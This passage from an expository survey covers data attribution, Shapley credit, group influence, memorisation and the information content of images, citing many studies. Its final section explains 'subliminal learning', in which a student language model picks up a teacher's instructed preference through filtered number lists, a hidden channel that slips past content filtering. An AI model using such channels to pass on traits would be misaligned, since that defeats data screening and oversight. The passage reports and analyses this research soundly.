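A more radical approach drops the requirement that the parts add up. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, defines the information common to all sources separately from the information available from at least one. A simple formula links the sizes of the intersection and union of sets, but Kolchinsky argues that there is no reason to expect the same of information. There are then two kinds of unique information. The first is A's information minus what A and B have in common. The second is the information available from at least one of them minus B's information.

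Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give explicit formulas for two sources. For more than two, they also abandon the rule that the whole equals the sum of its parts, and define unique and synergistic information directly. Matthias and colleagues object that the resulting quantities no longer fit their names, because any information in A must be either available from B or not, so the redundant and unique parts should add up to all the information A provides.

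The conflict over three sources is less of a problem for a single training example, because we can treat the example as one source and the rest of the data as the other, then apply the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. Rauh and colleagues show that, under this definition, if the target stays the same, adding data to the rest never raises an example's unique information, and adding members to a group never lowers the group's. This guarantee doesn't apply when the target is the trained weights, because extra data change the target too. The theorem still rules out a complete account, with all the properties listed above, of which information belongs to each example, each pair and each larger group.

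### Sharing credit with Shapley values

A platform that pays its contributors may need only a number for each of them, and the numbers should add up to the amount it has to pay. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such problems in 1953, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019 under the name Data Shapley.

Imagine that the examples arrive one at a time, in random order, and that the company retrains the model after each arrival. The *Shapley value* of an example is the average improvement when it arrives:

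φ_i = average over all orders of [v(G ∪ {z_i}) − v(G)],

where G is the set of examples that came before z_i, and v(G) is the worth of a model trained only on G, such as its accuracy. With the two identical documents, whichever arrives first supplies the whole fact and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets half the credit. If any one of the five riverbank shots is enough to teach the model the view, each gets a fifth.

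Some of the experiments described earlier average over random halves of the data, which gives a different answer. A riverbank shot then matters only when the other four are missing, so it gets 1/16 of the credit. The five together get 5/16, and the remaining 11/16 is not assigned to any example.

If worth means information about a target, we can write the Shapley value for two sources in terms of the four parts. Half the time A arrives first and adds R + U_A. Otherwise it arrives second and adds U_A + Syn. The average is

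φ_A = U_A + (R + Syn)/2.

The Shapley rule needs only ordinary mutual information, so it avoids the dispute over how to measure redundancy. But it doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy. The two identical documents get half the credit each, as do the two documents about the ferry and the bridge. Deleting one of the identical documents loses no information, while deleting one of the other pair loses the answer, so a Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a document.

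Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two examples that always add the same amount get equal shares. An example that never adds anything gets nothing. If the company measures worth as the sum of two scores, an example's share is the sum of its shares for each score. The rule can give results that many people would call unfair, even though these conditions sound fair. Suppose the fog picture, z_1, is the only source for some valuable feature, and a stranger uploads nine copies of it. If any one of the ten pictures is enough, the photographer's share falls from all of the credit to a tenth, and the stranger gets the other nine tenths. If the company counts contributors instead of pictures, each of them gets half. Neither version gives priority to the person who took the picture, because the rule averages over all orders of arrival.

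The rule also gives equal weight to every size of G. In a collection of a million pictures, models trained with fewer than 10,000 pictures get 1% of the weight. They can account for more than 1% of an example's value, because an example often adds most when few others can replace it. They account for about 5% of the value of each of the five riverbank shots. A company that would never train on so few pictures may not want to base payments on these models. An exact calculation also requires the worth of every possible subset, so in practice the company would have to estimate each example's value from a sample of subsets.

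### Estimating the effect of a group

When somebody asks the company to delete a particular group of examples, it needs to know their joint effect. With influence functions, the usual method is to add up the members' separate scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for how the members interact. For a group G and a measurement m, such as the loss on a new photograph, they estimate

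change when G is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇mᵀ u_G + (1/2n²) u_Gᵀ H_m u_G,

where u_G is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ_i over the members of the group, and H_m is the table of second derivatives of the measurement. The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of members, which is positive when both examples push the measurement in similar directions and negative when they push in opposite ones. (It also includes each example paired with itself.)

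The eight 5s and two 15s have a mean of 7, so the loss, defined as half the squared error on a new number, 5, is 2. The standard formula predicts that removing one 15 lowers the loss by 1.6, and therefore that removing both lowers it by 3.2, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. The second term adds back 1.28, giving a predicted fall of 1.92, compared with a true fall of 2.

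For a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that the correction depends on the labels. Similar examples with the same label overlap, so adding both helps less than their separate scores suggest. If their labels differ, they complement each other, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

The researchers tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples, for which the standard sum works badly. They removed each group, retrained from scratch and compared the measured effects with the predictions. The correction gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the standard sum's.

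They also used it to choose training data. From about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, they selected 13,534 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and repeated this for seven tests. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores averaged 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from choosing at random. In experiments with small image classifiers, the same approach had picked examples from only a few classes, so redundancy is the likely cause here too. With the correction, which penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen, the average rose to 66.85. On a set of school arithmetic problems, however, the corrected method scored 52.69, while choosing examples that resembled the test questions scored 58.44.

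The correction applies only to the step from the weights to the measurement. The method still estimates the shift in the weights by adding the members' separate shifts. If the estimated shift is zero for each of two identical documents, it is also zero for the pair, and so is the correction. The method can therefore miss the case that opened this section. Another approach, from 2020, corrects the shift in the weights instead, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable.

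Even a correct total may hide large effects within a group. The joint effect of the 15 and the −5 was zero because their large individual effects cancelled. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divide a group into clusters whose members affect the model in similar ways, then estimate a weight for each cluster's effect. This reveals cancellation, and it predicted changes in loss better than the usual sum. But they checked these predictions against the response function of Bae and colleagues, which starts from the finished model, so the result doesn't show that the method predicts retraining any better.

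Both methods require someone to choose the group first. Heo and colleagues tested sets of similar examples, while Choi and colleagues drew theirs at random. The 1,006 photographs of the bridge form more than 10³⁰² possible groups, so the company can't try them all. If it groups them by contributor, the five riverbank shots stay together, but each of the thousand tourists' pictures is on its own and may appear to contribute almost nothing. If it groups them by subject, the tourists' pictures together may account for most of what the model learned about the bridge. A tourist can withdraw only their own photograph, but its effect depends on whether the other 999 stay.

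## Memorisation and rare examples

The information unique to an example may be useless or even unwelcome, such as a stranger's face in a photo, or it may be the most valuable in the collection, such as the only X-ray of a rare disease. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a model often has to learn both kinds to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman defines the *memorisation* of a training example's label as

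mem(z_i) = Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] − Pr[h_{S_-i}(x_i) = y_i],

where h_S is a classifier trained on S, h_{S_-i} is one trained without z_i, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. This is self-influence, with a correct label as the measurement. An ordinary picture of a dog scores about 0, because a classifier that had never seen it would still call it a dog. A score near 1 means that the classifier gets the label right only because it trained on that picture. On average, memorisation equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, so a classifier that gets 100% of its training images right but only 75% of new ones has an average score of about 0.25.

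Textbooks usually treat such a gap as a fault and advise developers to limit a model's complexity so that it learns the patterns and ignores the errors. But standard networks fit 95–100% of their training data, including images with wrong labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which a network fitted 91% of ImageNet after researchers replaced every label with a random one.

### The long-tail argument

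Feldman's explanation starts from the many *subpopulations* within each class. Pictures of birds, for instance, vary by species, viewpoint and background, such as foliage or sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a collection of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorising that one example should raise accuracy on new pictures by about 1/n if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all pictures, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer.

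One example isn't enough to determine how common its subpopulation is. Suppose a collection of n pictures is drawn from a world with 100 uncommon kinds of scene, each making up 1/n of all pictures, and 100,000 very rare kinds, each a thousand times rarer. About 37 of the uncommon kinds will appear exactly once in the collection, and so will about 100 of the very rare ones. A learning algorithm that ignores all 137 pictures loses about 37/n in accuracy. It can't distinguish the 37 useful pictures from the other 100, so it does best to memorise them all.

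Feldman's theorem makes this precise. If examples that appear once are the only ones a learner fails to fit, then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ_1 × (expected number of such examples it gets wrong),

with τ_1 = E[α²(1 − α)^{n−1}] / E[α(1 − α)^{n−1}],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The weight α(1 − α)^{n−1} is proportional to the chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once, so τ_1 is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. In the example with 137 pictures, it is about 0.27/n.

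For a more realistic case, Feldman takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner gets wrong raises its error by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

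The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a picture is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner should fit it, even though the label will sometimes be wrong. But in a subpopulation with many examples, the other examples show what the correct label is, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

The argument assumes that the learner can't do well on a subpopulation without seeing a member of it. This may not hold for the fog picture, z_1. If the model can do well on similar pictures without seeing one, it doesn't need to memorise z_1, however unusual it looks.

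### Tests on real images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in 2020 with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The images with the highest scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, as the theory predicts.

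The theory also predicts that a memorised image should help with new images of the same rare kind. To check this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

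Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Some of the benefit of keeping these training images is an accident of how people collected the pictures. The pairs with an influence above 0.4, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. In most of the other pairs, the two images looked alike but came from different sources, which is better evidence for the theory.

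Removing an image removes everything the network learns from it, so this experiment doesn't isolate the value of memorising it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the images and discouraged memorisation instead. They gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer to predict that label from the network's internal features. Random labels follow no pattern, so the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although the rest of the network had trained only on the true labels. The researchers then penalised the network for producing features that made the random labels predictable.

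On the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and did not improve it on small portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalty left the network unable to recognise the classes with few training images. When the researchers added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty helped a lot. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the data contain too few examples of each kind and harms when there are plenty.

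This fits Feldman's theory fairly well, but the gain in accuracy on ImageNet is hard to interpret. The penalty applied to the network's last layer, where memorisation fell, but memorisation rose in several earlier layers. When the penalty applied to all twelve layers, memorisation fell throughout and the gain disappeared.

Some memorisation seems avoidable in language models. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. The students generalised better, and their memorisation rate was 2.4 times lower on one collection of web text. This is consistent with Feldman's bound, which applies to learners that have only the examples, because a student also has the teacher's outputs.

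### When a learner must store irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem is about labels, which contain only a few bits each. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked whether an accurate learner must sometimes store the rest of the example too. They measured

I(X; M | P),

where X is the training set, M the trained model and P the true distribution that the data come from. This is what the model reveals about the training data to somebody who already knows everything general about their source. For certain tasks with n examples of d bits each, the researchers proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store at least a fixed fraction of all nd bits. The result holds for every training method and every type of model.

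In one of the tasks, each example is a string of bits that belongs to a cluster. Every cluster has a small set of positions with fixed values, which the learner isn't told, and the other bits are set by coin tosses. The learner sees some labelled strings and must then name the cluster of a new one.

Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits, each cluster fixes 500 of them, and the learner has seen one string from each of 1,000 clusters. It cannot tell which 500 bits matter. If it stores the strings whole, a new string should match the one from its own cluster in about 5,250 positions and each of the others in about 5,000, give or take 50, so the right one is easy to identify. If it stores only 1,000 positions from each string, the expected matches are 525 and 500, give or take 16, and dozens of the 999 wrong strings will usually match better than the right one by luck. To be accurate, the learner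 must therefore store much of every string, although 95% of the bits are irrelevant to the task.

Brown and colleagues proved a stronger result for another task, in which each subpopulation has a hidden reference string. Each example is a noisy copy of the beginning of that string, labelled with the next bit. A later question may concern any position, so every bit the learner has seen could matter. They showed that, as accuracy approaches the best possible, the model must contain nearly all the information in a large share of the examples.

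These theorems are about how much information the model contains, not whether anyone could extract it. However, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the cluster task. Using only the classifiers' outputs, they recovered on average over 97% of the bits of the examples that were alone in their cluster.

The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- **Many examples are the only ones of their kind.** With as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the subpopulations appear exactly once. With much more data, none do, and the result no longer applies.
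- **The subpopulations are independent.** Nothing the learner finds out about one cluster tells it which bits matter in another.
- **The learner comes close to the best possible accuracy for the data it has.** A less accurate model may store less.

Real photographs probably meet the first assumption in part, as the 1,298 ImageNet test images suggest, but they clearly don't meet the second. A network trained on thousands of X-rays of common diseases could learn that exposure and the angle of the shoulders don't matter, then discard those details from its one X-ray of a rare disease. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a big simplification for images and text. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it, as long as the learner still can't tell useful details from irrelevant ones. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular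 Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far the result applies to typical datasets.

More examples of the same kind reduce the need to memorise. With ten strings from one cluster, the learner can keep only the positions where all ten agree, which are the 500 fixed positions and about 19 others that agree by chance. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) works out how quickly the required information falls. In the cluster task, each further example reduces it by a factor of about four. For clusters with a bell-shaped distribution, which are closer to the numbers inside a neural network, the total falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and no accurate method can do much better.

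### Measuring memorisation by compression

The quantity in these theorems can't be measured for a single finished model, because it averages over many possible training sets. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, proposed a version for one model and one text. They begin by noting that producing a text doesn't prove the model memorised it. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have seen the answer or may be able to multiply.

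Their definition uses compression. A model that finds a text likely can help to encode it in fewer bits, since a text with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a *reference model*, which stands for general knowledge of the source. The *unintended memorisation* of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference already saves. With the estimates they use, this is

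mem_U(x) = max(0, log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)]).

If the reference can do the multiplication, both models find the answer likely and the score is about zero.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences contain no general patterns to learn, and their true distribution is known, which gives an exact reference for measuring memorisation. As the researchers added sequences, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

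Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same procedure with another family of models and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts until they got every one right, and measured 2.04 to 2.19 for the larger sets. They also describe earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. The figure also depends on which parameters are counted. For the largest set of facts, 99% of the parameters were in the table that stores a list of numbers for each token. Counting only the other 1% would give about 150 bits per parameter.

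Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would average about 0.002 bits per token. But memorisation need not be spread evenly, so a few unusual documents could still take up thousands of bits each.

The true distribution of real text is unknown, so measuring memorisation requires choosing a reference model. Morris and colleagues tried two. When the reference was a model of the same size trained on all the available text, memorisation fell as the training set grew. When it was a stronger "oracle" model, memorisation first rose, while the smaller model predicted its few training texts better than the oracle did. It then fell as the smaller model began to generalise and did worse on average than the oracle.

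The choice can matter even more for a single example. Suppose two documents in the training set contain the same ten-digit phone number, and the model has learned to complete it with near certainty:

| Reference | Memorisation of the number |
|---|---|
| The true source, in which all numbers are equally likely | about 33 bits |
| The model retrained without one of the two documents | about 0 bits, if the remaining copy is enough to learn it |
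| A larger model that trained on the same documents and also learned the number | about 0 bits |

With the first reference, the result is what the owner of the phone number would expect. With the second, the score becomes a leave-one-out effect, which has the usual problem with duplicates. With the third, the number counts as general knowledge because another model also memorised it. The measurements on text have this last weakness, because Morris and colleagues chose references whose training data included those texts.

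### A wrong label, a private detail and a rare disease

A hospital might train a classifier on X-rays that include one with the wrong diagnosis, one with the patient's name in the corner, and the only picture of a rare disease. All three contain something unique, but the hospital should treat them differently. It should correct the label of the first, erase the name from the second, and keep the third if the patient agrees.

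A private detail is the easiest to separate, because it occupies only part of the example. *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* describes training a model on data in which only one image contains a unique feature, such as a name on an X-ray. The researchers removed pixels from only that feature and measured how their memorisation score changed. Feldman's score could miss such a detail completely, because a classifier trained with the X-ray may store the name but predict the patient's diagnosis no better than one trained without it.

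Mislabelled examples are hard to tell from rare ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that a classifier could be about equally uncertain throughout training about a mislabelled image of a mole and a difficult but correctly labelled one. They therefore also recorded whether its prediction matched the given label. During training, the classifier usually came to predict the given label for difficult, correctly labelled images, but mostly continued to predict a different label for mislabelled ones.

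*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) studies which examples a classifier forgets when training continues on different data. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that the classifier forgets both mislabelled and rare examples, but forgets the mislabelled ones much faster.

Both methods are likely to be least reliable for the only X-ray of a rare disease. No other X-ray supports its label, so the classifier may keep predicting a different label, just as it would if the label were wrong. No one can tell from the training data whether the label is correct, but a doctor can find out by re-examining the patient.

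The rare X-ray would be valuable for diagnosing other patients with the same disease, as in the pairs of training and test examples that Feldman and Zhang found. To measure that value, the hospital would need a second X-ray of the disease to test the model on. Average accuracy over all patients would hardly change if the hospital deleted its only X-ray of the disease from the training data.

A patient with a rare disease may also have the most to lose if a hospital keeps their record in the training data. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* warns that a model may memorise details of such patients, which an attacker could then extract. Deleting the most exposed records may not solve the problem for long. The review describes what Carlini and colleagues call the "Onion Effect", in which removing the outliers most vulnerable to privacy attacks makes other records vulnerable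 that had seemed safe.

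## Irrelevant variation in images

Researchers use the term *nuisance factors* for irrelevant details such as the exposure of an X-ray. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as any random quantity n that affects the image x but provides no information about the task y:

I(y;n) = 0.

If the task is to decide whether a photograph shows a certain bridge, the usual examples of irrelevant variation are lighting, viewpoint, occlusion (something in front of the bridge) and random noise from the camera's sensor.

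The definition is stricter than everyday usage. If most people photograph this bridge on clear days, a grey sky is weak evidence that a picture shows something else, so the weather isn't a nuisance for this task. Few people would say the weather had anything to do with the bridge. A quantity can also be uninformative by itself but still help someone interpret the image, as in the synergy described earlier. For example, the colour of the light is not evidence of whether a car is white or yellow, but knowing it helps someone judge the car's colour from the image.

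Achille and Soatto prove that, for any task with a limited set of answers, we can write the image as x = f(y, n), where y is the right answer and n is a nuisance independent of y. The proof shows only that such an n exists. n need not correspond to a recognisable property of the scene, such as the position of the sun.

### Invariance and discarded information

A network turns an image into a series of *representations*, one at each layer. A representation z is *sufficient* if it keeps everything the image reveals about the task, and *invariant* to a nuisance if I(z;n) = 0. Achille and Soatto show that for any sufficient representation,

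I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the information that z keeps about the image beyond what the task needs. Suppose an image consists of four independent fair bits. One records whether the bridge is there, and the others record the light, the viewpoint and whether somebody is in the way. A representation that keeps all four has 4 − 1 = 3 bits more than the task needs, all of them nuisance. One that keeps only two, including the bridge bit, contains at most one bit of nuisance, and one that keeps only the bridge bit contains none.

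Some nuisance always comes close to the limit, so a network can be insensitive to all nuisances only by keeping as little information about the image as the task allows. Narrow or noisy layers help by limiting how much information passes through. If the last layer is still sufficient for the task, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as the layers before it.

### How many bits a photograph contains

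A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Lossless compression, which allows every value to be recovered exactly, gives a rough measure of how much information the image contains. *A Learned Pixel-by-Pixel Lossless Image Compression Method with 59K Parameters* (2022) reports 3.06 bits per value for the JPEG 2000 format and 2.49 to 2.99 for methods that use neural networks. At 3 bits per value, the image takes about 590,000 bits. A label that picks one of 1,000 equally common classes has just under 10 bits, so a representation sufficient for predicting the label needs only about one bit for every 59,000 in the compressed image.

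The figure of 3 bits varies with the compressor and the pictures, but not enough to change the comparison with the label much. In tests on four collections of full-size photographs, *Entropy Is Invariant, Codelength Is Not* (2026) reports rates from 4.48 bits for the common PNG format down to 2.16 for the best learned method. Tiny pictures compress less well because neighbouring pixels differ more. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, *Practical Full Resolution Learned Lossless Image Compression* (2018) reports 6.42 bits for PNG and 3.83 for a neural network.

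Compressed length is only an upper limit on the true average information, and better models keep lowering that limit. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it has fallen from 4.14 bits per value, with a compressor from 2016, to 2.37. Sensor noise sets a floor, because no model can predict it. If each value contained independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, the noise alone would take about 2 bits per value.

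Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, calculated how much of an image's compressed code describes detail that people can't see. Their model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in 1,000 steps. It can also compress an image by encoding the large features first and the fine detail last. On CIFAR-10, everything up to the final step took 1.78 bits per color value. The image at that point had a root-mean-square error of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, and correcting it took another 1.97 bits per value. So about 53% of the code described differences that Ho and colleagues call imperceptible.

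That share depends on the model. Normally distributed random errors of that size have an entropy of 1.97 bits, so the model in effect treats the last layer of detail as pure noise. The 2025 compressor needs only 2.37 bits for the whole picture, compared with 3.75 for the older model, so some of what the older model used extra bits to encode must have been predictable.

### The argument from nuisance detail

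The paper on model disgorgement mentions nuisance factors as a difficulty without explaining how they cause it. We can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Almost every photograph contains nuisance detail that no other photograph in the collection contains.
2. Shannon information (entropy and mutual information, after the founder of the theory, Claude Shannon) counts every bit alike, whatever the bit describes.
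3. Training passes this detail on to the model.
4. So nearly every photograph gives the model a lot of unique information, and the amount says little about what people would call the picture's content.

The claim that photographs are unique holds well for images straight from a camera. The five riverbank shots of the bridge, z_2 to z_6, look almost the same. But if they have as much sensor noise as in the calculation above, someone who had four of them and knew exactly how the gull and the camera had moved would still need about 400,000 bits to reproduce the fifth. The exceptions are exact copies and pictures without sensor noise, such as logos and screenshots.

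Entropy counts all bits alike. If we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same fixed way, the entropy of the collection stays the same, though nobody could recognise the scenes. A photograph of gravel usually has more bits than a portrait because gravel is harder to predict, whether or not anyone cares about the extra detail. Shannon's theory does let us ignore irrelevant detail if we first choose a target, because mutual information with that target counts only the bits that bear on it.

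The claim that training passes this detail on to the weights is the weakest step in the argument. A picture may contain 590,000 bits of information, but Harutyunyan and colleagues define its unique information as only what reaches the weights. Ho and colleagues found that their model compressed its training images better than new ones by at most 0.03 bits per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference is at most about 92 bits out of 11,500. By this measure, the model kept on average less than 1% of the information peculiar to each training image.

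Classifiers may need even less information in their weights. In Achille and Soatto's experiments on CIFAR-10, the information a network needed to fit random labels grew in proportion to the number of images. With the real labels, it levelled off as the number of images increased. Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the learner can't tell which details are irrelevant.

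Nuisance detail makes up nearly all the information in a photograph, but not necessarily in what the model takes from it, so the argument proves less than it seems to. The problem involves fewer bits than the argument suggests, but it remains. An average of 92 bits is enough to store nearly three ten-digit phone numbers, and the average isn't enough to tell whether those bits describe a face, the fog or sensor noise. The model may also have stored a few images in much more detail than the average suggests.

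### Information that an observer can use

One response is to count only the information that an observer with limited abilities can use for a given task. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. By Shannon's measure, the messages reveal the enemy's plans because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode them, but an ordinary reader would learn nothing from them.

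Xu and colleagues describe the observer by a set of prediction rules, V. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input at all, and gives a probability for every possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

and H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees no input. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference,

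I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The set V must allow the observer to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

In the XOR example, where Y records whether two coin tosses differ, the tosses together provide one bit of Shannon information about Y. But an observer who can use only logistic regression has to add up a separate score for each coin, and no such sum predicts Y better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. Adding a third input that records whether the coins differ raises it to one bit. Processing data can therefore add usable information, although it can never add Shannon information. This fits the way a network turns pixels into features that make the label easy to predict.

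*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a way to measure information for a single example by comparing the probability of its label with and without the input. With 1,000 equally common classes, if the best rule gives a photograph's label a probability of 0.5, the photograph provides log₂(0.5/0.001), or about 9 bits. If the label is wrong and the rule gives it a probability of 0.0001, the result is −3.3 bits, because the observer would have predicted that label better without the photograph.

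Usable information excludes sensor noise, as intended, because noise doesn't help anyone name the bridge. But it measures how well an image predicts an answer, and any of the thousand tourists' pictures may do that equally well, so it doesn't by itself show what a model learned from one example.

The result also depends on who chooses the task. The fog in z_1 is a nuisance for a program that names bridges, but it is part of the task for a generator that must draw this bridge in fog. The stranger's face at the railing is a nuisance for both, unless someone asks the generator for that face. A company that measures information about bridges would give the face no weight, even if the stranger wants it removed.

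### Separating structure from randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to avoid choosing a task. They imagine compressing a whole dataset, X, in two parts: a program P that gives a probability for every possible dataset, and the bits needed to pick out the actual one. Only programs that run within a time limit, T, are allowed. Let P* be the program that minimises the total length,

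|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The *epiplexity* of the data is |P*|, the length of the best program. The *time-bounded entropy* is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that remains unpredictable.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program generates from a short random key. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and find the pattern, but under a realistic limit the numbers look like coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, these numbers also have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

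Nobody can search through all programs, so epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. The simpler of the paper's two methods adds up how far the loss on each new batch of data exceeds the final model's loss on the same batch. If the losses on five batches are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the final model's loss is 4 bits on each, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

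In a comparison of web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M (a large collection of small images), the images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, or structural information. More than 99% of their information was random, such as exact pixel values. This supports the disgorgement paper's remark about images, but structure was also a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess, so images differ from other data only in degree.

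Epiplexity is harder to apply to one photograph. Finzi and colleagues define it for whole datasets, and their two methods of estimating it typically give values that differ several-fold, so the contribution of one picture among millions would be far too small to detect. They also stress that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure it quantifies is relevant to any particular task.

A more serious objection is that random content can matter. Finzi and colleagues list randomly generated access keys, which work like passwords, among the things with almost no learnable content. That is right when measuring what helps a model generalise. But if a training document contains somebody's password, the password is the part they want the model to forget, and epiplexity puts it in the same category as sensor noise.

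### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment in which detail that means nothing to people changed how a model behaved, and named the effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers. They then train another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without giving it the instruction. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal.

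In the best of eight settings tested with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the student, a method called LoRA, and with the smallest set the share was 1.0%. The effect also depended on the text that opened each conversation, and when the researchers left out the opening text used in training, the best student's share dropped to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the effect when they trained all the weights of a smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

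In an image version of the experiment, the teacher is a small network that learns to classify handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs that are left out of its training. The student then learns to copy only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise, as Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Its training includes no digits or labels. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student with three spare outputs in the original experiment classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

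This works because teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher by a small shift, d, and let J be the table of rates at which the spare outputs for a noise image respond to each weight. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by about

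η Jᵀ J d.

The dot product of this move with d is η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the image shows, a small step either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect. The digit outputs depend on the same earlier layers, and Li and colleagues prove for a simplified case that these outputs shift in a direction that favours the right answers. If the two networks start from different random weights, most of the gap between them comes from that difference and is unrelated to digits. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the effect required both networks to start from the same weights.

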